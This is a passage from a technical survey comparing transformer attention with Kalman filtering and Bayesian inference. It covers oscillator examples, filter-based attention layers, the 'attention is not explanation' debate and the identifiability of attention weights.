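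Training was sometimes difficult even when the input included all the parameters. When the transition matrices were pure rotations or reflections from the start, the loss did not fall, so the researchers introduced them gradually over 50,000 steps. Size also mattered in experiments on a nonlinear system, where smaller transformers were more like the regression methods and larger ones were more like nonlinear filters.

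Inferring an unknown system may also require depth. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, study sequences in which the state is fully visible, x_t = Wx_{t−1} + noise. No filtering is needed, because a predictor that knew W would just multiply the latest state by it. They construct transformers with linear attention that estimate W by least squares. This requires inverting a matrix, and each layer performs one step of an iterative inversion method. With a number of layers proportional to log T, the squared error is at most of order log(T)/T.

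A single linear-attention layer of a restricted form has a worst-case error that provably stays above a fixed positive number, however long the sequence is. The one-dimensional case shows why. With noise variance 1, the average of x_t² approaches v = 1/(1 − w²), and the average product of neighbouring values approaches wv. Dividing the second average by the first gives w, but the layer can only add multiples of them, a·wv + b·v. With a = −0.51 and b = 0.63, the layer gives the right answer for w = 0.5 and w = 0.9, but it gives 0.54 for w = 0.7.

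Softmax includes a division, so this lower bound doesn't apply to ordinary attention. Cole and colleagues also leave open whether a fixed number of layers greater than one would be enough. Their result concerns learning the system rather than estimating a hidden state, but a transformer that faces an unknown system has to do both, because the Kalman weights depend on parameters it must first learn.

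### Attention and known lag coefficients

These in-context studies compare predictions, not attention weights. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, get closer to the weights by training a single attention head on oscillators. A mass on a lightly damped spring, measured at regular intervals without noise, follows the exact rule

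$$x(t+1)=a_1x(t)+a_2x(t-1),$$

so the right coefficient for each lag is known. The head receives the two latest displacements. The researchers removed the MLP and the residual path, which leaves only the attention average times a learned number m:

$$\hat x(t+1)=m\left[\alpha\,x(t)+(1-\alpha)\,x(t-1)\right].$$

(They also mark each displacement's position by adding a learned number, which contributes a constant.) The attention weights α and 1 − α are positive, so both coefficients must have the same sign as m.

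A spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre has coefficients of about −0.4 and −0.98. A head can reproduce them with attention weights of 0.3 and 0.7 multiplied by m = −1.4. The trained head followed the oscillation closely. The researchers also treated the head's effective coefficients as a recursion and found that it most strongly amplifies frequencies near the spring's natural frequency.

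A softer spring, at 500 newtons per metre, has coefficients of about 1.24 and −0.98. This rule extrapolates from the difference between two displacements, while a head with positive weights can only average them. The trained head's output still looked like an oscillation but lacked the peak at the natural frequency, which Duthé and colleagues call oversmoothing. Two heads whose outputs have opposite signs solved the problem, as they do for negative eigenvalues in Mess3.

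The stiff spring is a favourable case partly because of the measurement rate. The coefficient a₁ is negative only with fewer than four measurements per oscillation. At 25 measurements per second, the stiff spring has 3.5 per oscillation and the soft one has 7. Measuring the stiff spring 50 times per second would change its a₁ to about 1.25, and a single head would fail on it too. A lightly damped oscillator therefore normally has coefficients of mixed sign when it is measured often enough to show the shape of its oscillation.

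The researchers also tried two masses joined by springs. The transformer recovered both natural frequencies from three time steps when it received both displacements, but needed four when it received only one. This agrees with the theory of linear systems, in which a rule for two combined oscillations needs four lags. For the masses and springs they used, at 25 measurements per second, the rule's coefficients are about −0.07, 0.00, −0.13 and −0.94, starting with the most recent time step. Because these are all negative or almost zero, a single head with non-negative attention weights and a negative m can come very close to the rule. The success therefore depended on the signs of the coefficients as well as on the number of lags.

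### An oscillator with a residual path

An oscillator without damping that takes 12 steps to complete a cycle follows the rule

$$x(t+1)=1.732\,x(t)-x(t-1).$$

One such sequence is 0, 1, 1.732, 2, 1.732, 1, 0, −1 and so on. To predict it, an attention-only head would need mα = 1.732 and m(1 − α) = −1. That gives m = 0.732 and α = 2.37, but an attention weight can't exceed 1. Letting the attention depend on the displacements doesn't help, because the value after 1.732 and 1 is 0, and an average of two positive numbers with positive weights is always positive. The head could output 0 there only if m were zero, and then it would predict zero every time.

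The head in an ordinary transformer also has a residual path, which carries the current input around the attention layer. With a linear readout, this adds a term r·x(t):

$$\hat x(t+1)=r\,x(t)+m\left[\alpha\,x(t)+(1-\alpha)\,x(t-1)\right].$$

Now the head can put all its attention on x(t − 1), with m = −1 and r = 1.732. (A softmax weight can't be exactly 1, but it can be as close to 1 as necessary.) Other divisions of attention work equally well if m and r change to match:

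| Attention on x(t) | Attention on x(t − 1) | m | r | Resulting coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.732 | 1.732 and −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 2.732 | 1.732 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −10 | 10.732 | 1.732 and −1 |

All three transformers make identical, perfect predictions. Someone reading the attention weights in the first row would conclude that only x(t − 1) matters, although x(t) has the larger coefficient. In the last row, they would conclude that x(t) matters nine times as much as x(t − 1). Multiplying the attention weight on x(t − 1) by m gives its correct coefficient, −1, in every case. For x(t), the calculation must also include the contribution of the residual path.

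The oscillator rule is the optimal predictor only when the measurements are exact. With noisy measurements it is a poor choice, because the variance of the noise in its prediction is 1.732² + 1² = 4 times that of a single measurement. Suppose the oscillation itself remains undisturbed, and the Kalman filter begins with almost no information about its size or phase. After 12 noisy measurements, one full cycle, its weights for predicting the next value are, latest first,

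$$0.144,\ 0.083,\ 0,\ -0.083,\ -0.144,\ -0.167,\ -0.144,\ -0.083,\ 0,\ 0.083,\ 0.144,\ 0.167.$$

These weights reduce the noise variance to one sixth of a single measurement's. The oldest measurement has the largest positive weight because it came exactly one cycle before the value to be predicted. With a single head, the residual path is no longer enough to match these weights, since it can correct only the weight on the latest measurement, and the other 11 include both positive and negative weights.

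### Attention layers built as filters

Some researchers have designed attention layers whose weights come from a filtering model. *Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) treats each token's internal vector as a noisy measurement of a hidden state that follows linear dynamics. The layer uses these dynamics to carry every past measurement forward to the current position, then computes each one's variance from the original measurement noise and the random disturbances since then. The attention weight is the precision (one divided by this variance) multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the carried-forward measurement disagrees with the current token.

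These weights differ from the Kalman filter's because the layer treats the carried-forward measurements as independent. In the random walk with unit variances, the latest measurement has an error variance of 1, the one before it 2, the one before that 3, and so on. The precisions are therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, before the layer adjusts for disagreement and rescales them to sum to one. But old measurements share most of their errors. The errors in measurements from nine and ten steps ago both include the same nine steps of the walk, so using both adds little information beyond using one. The Kalman filter accounts for this overlap, and its weights fall much faster, with each one 0.38 times the one before.

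With ten measurements, the rescaled precisions begin 0.34, 0.17 and 0.11. Used alone, they give an expected squared error of 1.17, compared with 0.618 for the Kalman filter and 1 for taking only the latest measurement. The disagreement factor would shift some weight back toward recent measurements. Racioppo acknowledges that the layer overcounts evidence, and more so in longer contexts. The reason for departing from the Kalman filter is that some tokens may be far less reliable than the model expects. Attention can re-estimate the reliability of every old token at each position, which a recursive filter can't do for measurements it has already absorbed.

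The oscillator's mixed-sign weights are less of a problem for this layer, because its dynamics can include rotation. The layer rotates the value vectors according to their position before averaging them, then rotates the result back. In a cycle of 12 steps, a value from six steps earlier ends up rotated by 180 degrees, so a positive weight on it acts as a negative one.

*Dynamical Kernel Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) addresses the overcounting. Robust Filter Attention assumes that nothing is known in advance about past states, so even a very old token counts as a measurement of the present. The newer layer assumes that past states come from the long-run distribution of the process. In a stable process, the influence of a past state fades over time, so under this assumption a very old token gives no information about the present state.

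For a one-dimensional process that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, with a long-run variance of 1 and a measurement variance of 1, the older layer's assumption gives a precision of 1 at every lag. Under the newer layer's assumption, a token's information about the current state is 1 at lag 0, 0.68 at lag 1, 0.065 at lag 10 and 0.007 at lag 20, so the total stays bounded however long the context is. The newer layer also has an extra entry in the denominator for its existing estimate, so a head with little evidence can leave that estimate almost unchanged instead of spreading its attention over irrelevant tokens.

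The newer layer still scores each past token separately. Racioppo keeps this pairwise comparison because it lets attention pick out a relevant token from further back. In an exact filter, recent tokens override older ones that carry overlapping evidence, whether or not the recent ones are relevant.

Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, use the exact recursion instead. Each token supplies a value v_t, a key k_t that relates this value to the hidden state, and a precision Λ_t for how reliable it is. For one coordinate, with decay factor a and process noise p, the layer updates its own precision λ and its estimate μ by

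$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{a^2+p\,\lambda_{t-1}}+k_t^2\Lambda_t,\qquad \mu_t=a\left(1-\frac{k_t^2\Lambda_t}{\lambda_t}\right)\mu_{t-1}+\frac{k_t\Lambda_t}{\lambda_t}\,v_t.$$

When a, p, k and Λ all equal 1, this is the random walk. The precision converges to 1.618, so the new value gets a weight of 1/1.618 = 0.618. Substituting each update into the next gives the same Kalman weights as before. The researchers display such weights as a triangular matrix with one row per position, like an attention map. Each precision update corresponds to a two-by-two matrix. Multiplying these matrices combines several updates into one, so the layer can process a whole training sequence in parallel.

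In this layer, the weights on past values equal a Kalman filter's by design. But the filter is optimal for the network's learned model of its own internal vectors, in which the tokens determine the keys, values and precisions. That model needn't resemble the process that generated the data. The layer also tracks each coordinate separately, whereas the Kalman filter for the coupled masses must track how errors in different components are related. The decay factors are positive, so with fixed keys a coordinate can't produce the alternating weights that an oscillator needs.

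The layers do have practical benefits. Shaj and colleagues report that one or two of their blocks can track a sequence of permutations of five objects, a task for which ordinary attention needs more layers as the sequence grows. Racioppo trained small language models on contexts of 512 tokens and compared several versions of Robust Filter Attention with two common position encodings, RoPE and ALiBi. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the lag from each attention score. The table shows the version of Robust Filter Attention that predicted best at 512 tokens.

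| | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 202.36 |
| ALiBi | 28.59 | 26.30 |
| Robust Filter Attention | 27.54 | 37.19 |
| The same without lag-dependent precision | 27.69 | 62.83 |

The precision weights clearly help beyond the training length. At 4,096 tokens, a version with much stronger decay did better, with a perplexity of 28.16, but ALiBi's simple penalty did better still. At 512 tokens the differences are small, and ordinary attention with RoPE predicts nearly as well without any model of noise. Perplexity can't show whether ordinary attention learned similar weights or quite different ones that work equally well.

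Racioppo also shows that ordinary RoPE attention is a special case of the filtering formula, with no decay, no process noise, queries and keys of equal length, and no rotation of the values. Every past token is then equally reliable, whatever its lag, so the formula gives no reason to expect an ordinary RoPE head to have the declining weights of a Kalman filter. If a head does have such weights, it has learned them through its queries and keys.

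## Can attention weights mislead about what a transformer computes?

In the oscillator example, three heads with very different attention weights made identical predictions. That example was artificial, but trained transformers can also make the same predictions with different attention weights, and in some experiments those weights differ widely.

### Many attention patterns for one task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on Dyck languages, which consist of sequences of balanced brackets. Each closing bracket must match the latest unmatched opening bracket, so `[()]` is valid and `[(])` isn't. The standard check uses a stack, a list of unmatched opening brackets that grows when a bracket opens and shrinks when one closes. The stack acts as the hidden state, and the tokens so far determine it exactly. With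 two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting, it has 31 possible values. An attention head that imitated the stack would attend to the latest unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads with this attention pattern.

Wen and colleagues analyze a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. They prove that if the transformer predicts optimally at every length, the contributions of a matched pair to the second layer's attention sum must cancel. Inserting the same matched pair into a sequence repeatedly doesn't change the correct prediction, because matched pairs don't affect which bracket can close next. But if each pair added even a small vector to the sum, enough copies would outweigh all the other contributions, and the transformer could no longer tell which bracket was still open.

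Many different attention patterns satisfy this condition, because it requires only that the ratio between the attention on an opening bracket and on its partner be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. If the ratio is 2, the partner's value vector can point in the opposite direction from the opening bracket's and be twice as long. With suitable embeddings and a large enough MLP, the condition is also sufficient.

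A transformer can detect open brackets even with uniform attention. After `[()`, the vectors for the two round brackets cancel in the average and only the vector for `[` remains, from which the MLP can compute that the square bracket is still open. This transformer handles sequences of any length, although its attention weights don't reflect the bracket structure.

Transformers with two layers and one head, trained in the usual way, predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. Most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack, and the patterns varied with the random starting weights. For one test sequence, Wen and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the patterns from 40 random starts. The difference was 2.27 without position information and 2.20 with it, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the first layer could pass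 on only each bracket's type and depth, so the variation depends heavily on the architecture.

Some of the variety may also come from models learning different approximations. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, the models did much worse, so they hadn't learned an exact stack algorithm. Models in which the matched pairs came closer to cancelling were more accurate on these long sequences, and a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy further. The measure of cancellation includes the value vectors, which an attention heatmap leaves out.

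An attention pattern can also be easy to read but irrelevant. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy a bracket sequence, so that the output at each position was the token there. A one-layer model reached over 90% accuracy while seeming to attend only to closing brackets. In a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to particular bracket types and another to closing brackets. These patterns don't help with copying, because the residual path already carries each token to the output. An experimenter could catch this kind of misreading by replacing the heads' attention patterns, which would leave accuracy unchanged if the heads really are irrelevant.

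Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component at a time. They prove that looking at a single weight matrix has a similar problem, because transformers that compute different functions can share that matrix. They say their results don't contradict research that traces how the parts of a particular model work together.

Wen and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies that seem to disagree about whether readable heads matter. In one, researchers disabled one head at a time and found that the most important heads usually weren't the readable ones. In the other, researchers pruned heads while continuing to train the model, and most of the surviving heads had recognizable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on whether the other heads can adapt.

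### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, show that many sets of attention weights can give a head the same output even if its value vectors stay fixed. A head that attends to n positions has n attention weights. Adding a change δ to these weights has no effect on the output if

$$\sum_{s=1}^{n}\delta_s v_s=0,\qquad \sum_{s=1}^{n}\delta_s=0.$$

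The first equation keeps the output the same, and the second keeps the total weight at one. The value vectors span at most d_v dimensions, where d_v is the dimension of the head, so the equations impose at most d_v + 1 conditions. With more than d_v + 1 positions, the equations always have a nonzero solution δ. Softmax weights are all positive, so adding a small enough multiple of δ keeps them positive.

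Different attention weights can give the same output. If three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle position gets the most attention in the first case and the least in the second. In the two-cycle experiment, nanoGPT had one head with 16 dimensions. At position 54, the head's 54 attention weights could change in at least 37 independent directions without affecting the output.

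The possible changes may be small, though. If a head puts all its attention on one position, other weights can give the same output only if that position's value vector is a weighted average of the others. Sparse attention, like the stripes in the two-cycle heatmaps, therefore allows less change than the number of directions suggests.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also requires that the head could compute the alternative weights from queries and keys, which excludes many of them. If the keys are fixed, changing the query can move the weights in at most d_k independent directions, where d_k is the dimension of the keys. Keeping the output the same imposes up to d_v conditions on these changes, where d_v is the dimension of the values. In most transformers the two dimensions are equal, so if the value vectors span the whole space, there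 is usually no continuous range of alternatives. But training can change the keys too, so separately trained models can still have different attention weights.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output. They call the remainder effective attention, which differs from the effective weight, the product of attention weight and value vector. In the example with three positions, effective attention is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for both sets of weights. Effective attention can be negative in general and needn't sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another version that is unique and is still a probability distribution.

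In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective attention was the same as ordinary attention for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens. On longer sequences the two became less correlated. Effective attention also lacked ordinary attention's large peak on the separator marker in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the marker's value vectors are short.

However, effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that produce the head's output. It depends only on the output and the value vectors, so it can't show how the queries and keys produced that output.

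An experimenter can record the attention weights exactly, so the problem is only with inferring them from predictions. The freedom in the weights may partly explain why nanoGPT stayed near-optimal in the perturbation experiment even though its attention didn't follow the control weights.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers debated the related question of whether attention weights explain a network's predictions, mostly using recurrent networks instead of transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions and then take an attention-weighted average of the vectors for its words. The tasks included classifying movie reviews and medical records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, the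 weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

One of Jain and Wallace's measures of a word's importance was the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. In a recurrent network, the gradient's average rank correlation with attention was 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In simpler networks, where each vector depended on only one word, the correlation was about 0.65 for both. They suspected that the recurrent network's vectors mixed information from the whole text, so attention to a word's position wasn't necessarily attention to the word.

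They then searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Such weights existed for many texts but were harder to find for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their records were strong evidence for the diagnosis.

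Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. An average movie review has 179 tokens but only one output number, so it is unsurprising that alternatives exist.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. With uniform attention, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. They excluded the news tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". When they trained the same model from eight random starts, the attention weights for patients without diabetes already varied considerably between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less striking.

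Their most informative test used a simple network that processed each word separately. They gave it fixed attention weights from different sources and measured its F1 score. One source was an adversary, a complete model they had trained to reproduce the original model's predictions with different attention weights.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short sentences | Movie reviews |
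|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were useful to a completely different network, so they weren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the datasets, but just as useful for anemia. The trained adversaries also differed less from the original models than the alternatives Jain and Wallace found for individual texts.

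*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversary method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and sentence inference. Alternative weights may be rarer in these tasks, or the training method may fail to find them. A review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), describes the dispute as ending in a middle position, that attention weights aren't the single correct explanation of a prediction, but the experiments don't show that they explain nothing.

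Comparisons with filter weights can avoid some of the problems in this dispute. In a one-layer transformer, each value vector depends only on its own token and position, as in the simple networks where attention agreed better with the gradients. The experimenter can also choose a source on which uniform attention predicts badly. In a deeper transformer, value vectors after the first layer mix information from several positions, so attention to one position is harder to interpret.

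### Tracing why a head attends to a token

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were working more on what particular heads do and why. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) studies language models that copy an answer from a given text. Some heads in the circuits for this task attended almost entirely to the answer, and the researchers used one of them to find where in the text an answer came from. Other heads in the same circuits also attended to unrelated tokens. Attention can therefore be informative for a particular head and task, but researchers first have to establish which head matters.

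Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They break the space in which queries and keys interact into parts with recognizable meanings, such as a token's semantic category. An attention score is high when the query and key align in these parts, so the researchers can attribute the score to specific features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) similarly traces the attention score between one pair of tokens to features for large quantities and for opposites.

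These methods explain the attention score. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that determine a score may differ from the ones that matter for the head's output. A score can also depend on a very large number of feature pairs, some raising it and others lowering it. A head might attend to a token because of its position but pass on the token's identity, so an experimenter comparing the head to a filter would need to trace both.

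### Matching the exact posterior

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* goes further than most of the filter comparisons and proposes a mechanism for how transformers perform Bayesian inference. Its experiments, called Bayesian wind tunnels, use tasks with a known exact answer and far too many variants to memorize. Besides HMMs, they include an elimination task in which each sequence reveals a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. At step k, the best prediction gives equal probability to the 21 − k outputs that haven't appeared yet. The entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by only 0.003 bits on average, and the error was even smaller for HMMs.

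The paper also compares the full distributions, because two different distributions can have the same entropy. For HMMs, it reports an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, of 0.018. These two figures are inconsistent. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence this small limits the average total variation to

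$$\sqrt{0.00011/2}\approx 0.0074.$$

Either figure still means that the transformer's predictions are very close to optimal, but that doesn't show how the transformer produces them. In the elimination task, for instance, the transformer doesn't need a probability for each of the 20! possible mappings. A head could attend equally to all earlier outputs, and an MLP could then divide the probability among the outputs that haven't appeared yet.

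According to the paper, the first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. As evidence for the separate directions, it reports that the first layer's keys were unusually close to orthogonal. In the elimination model, the average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But independent random directions in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, so the keys were only slightly closer to orthogonal than chance. The HMM model's average was 0.061. If its keys have the model's full 256 dimensions, random vectors would average 0.050, which would make the keys less orthogonal than chance.

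The evidence for elimination is that queries in deeper layers align with fewer keys. The paper interprets this as attention focusing on the hypotheses that are still possible. This interpretation doesn't fit the task well, because attention can reach only tokens already in the sequence, and an output that has already appeared is no longer possible for a new input.

Removing parts of the model gives better evidence of what it computes than attention weights do. One head in the first layer mattered far more than any other for the elimination task. For HMMs, a nine-layer model trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 observations, but 1.79 bits at length 50. Attention in the top layers therefore matters for longer sequences, but this doesn't show that it performs a step of the forward recursion.

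Other results suggest that much of the calculation happens outside attention. When the researchers used linear probes to read the entropy of the exact answer from the model's vectors, most of the improvement in the probes' accuracy came from the MLPs. Late in training, the elimination model's attention patterns changed little while its predictions kept improving. The researchers conclude that attention mainly moves information to where the model uses it.

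In the same study, Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, also made accurate predictions. Its average entropy error on the HMMs was 0.024 bits, compared with 0.049 bits for the transformer in the same comparison. The study is strong evidence that small transformers can learn nearly exact inference, and moderate evidence about which parts they need. It doesn't compare the attention weights with the weights of any filter.

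### Belief propagation with any weights

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes the much more general claim that a transformer whose MLPs use the sigmoid function performs belief propagation whatever its weights are. Coppola proves this by constructing a graph from the transformer. Each token position becomes a variable, the attention weights become the connections, and the MLP's parameters determine how each variable combines the evidence it receives. One layer is then one round of a weighted form of belief propagation on this graph.

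The theorem is proved in the proof-checking language Lean. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the graph's definition makes the two computations the same. The theorem therefore applies equally to a transformer with random weights. Before training on Mess3, such a transformer would already be performing belief propagation in this sense, on a graph unrelated to Mess3's hidden states. Because the theorem holds both before and after training, it can't show what the model learned. The weighted-sum representation of a filter has the same limitation, since even a bad predictor can be written that way.

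Coppola replies that the theorem isn't trivial, because nobody designed transformers to perform belief propagation, yet each part corresponds to a step of the algorithm. This correspondence may be a useful way to think about the architecture, but for arbitrary weights it includes computations that combine evidence badly. If a statement starts at even odds and two independent sources each give it a probability of 0.8, the correct combined probability is 0.94. A head that averages the two gives 0.8, and with arbitrary weights nothing ensures that the MLP corrects this.

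A more informative theorem of Coppola's shows that if a sigmoid transformer computes exact posteriors for every input on a specified type of graph, its MLP must add the log-odds of the incoming evidence with equal weights, and its attention must pick out the correct neighbours. Most weights don't meet these conditions, so researchers could check whether a trained model's weights do.

Coppola's main experiment tests only the transformer's predictions. A small transformer with about 5,000 parameters learned to compute posteriors for two variables connected by one factor, with an average error of 0.00075. In this case, each posterior is just a ratio of sums of four input numbers, so the network could have learned it as an ordinary regression. The transformer also used a different activation function, ReLU, and Coppola acknowledges that its internal calculations needn't be those of belief propagation.

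### Predictions that could have failed

Attention weights can still be good evidence for a theory that rules out most possible patterns. For Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues' theory gives a decay factor of 0.55 without fitting anything to the attention weights. Suppose the factor would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the theory were false. Finding it within 0.02 of 0.55 would then be 25 times as likely if the theory were true as if it were false.

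A competing theory is harder to rule out when it predicts a similar number. The best linear sum for the same source has a decay factor of 0.47, so distinguishing it from 0.55 requires measuring the decay rate, not just looking at a plot.

Correctly predicting a transformer's attention pattern is more informative because many patterns can work equally well. If several patterns would give the same loss, low loss alone can't explain why training produced the predicted one. Such a prediction can also fail. The control weights gave a definite prediction for how the stripes would change when Kudre and colleagues altered the transition probabilities, and the attention weights didn't change that way. Coppola's theorem about arbitrary weights would have been compatible with either result.
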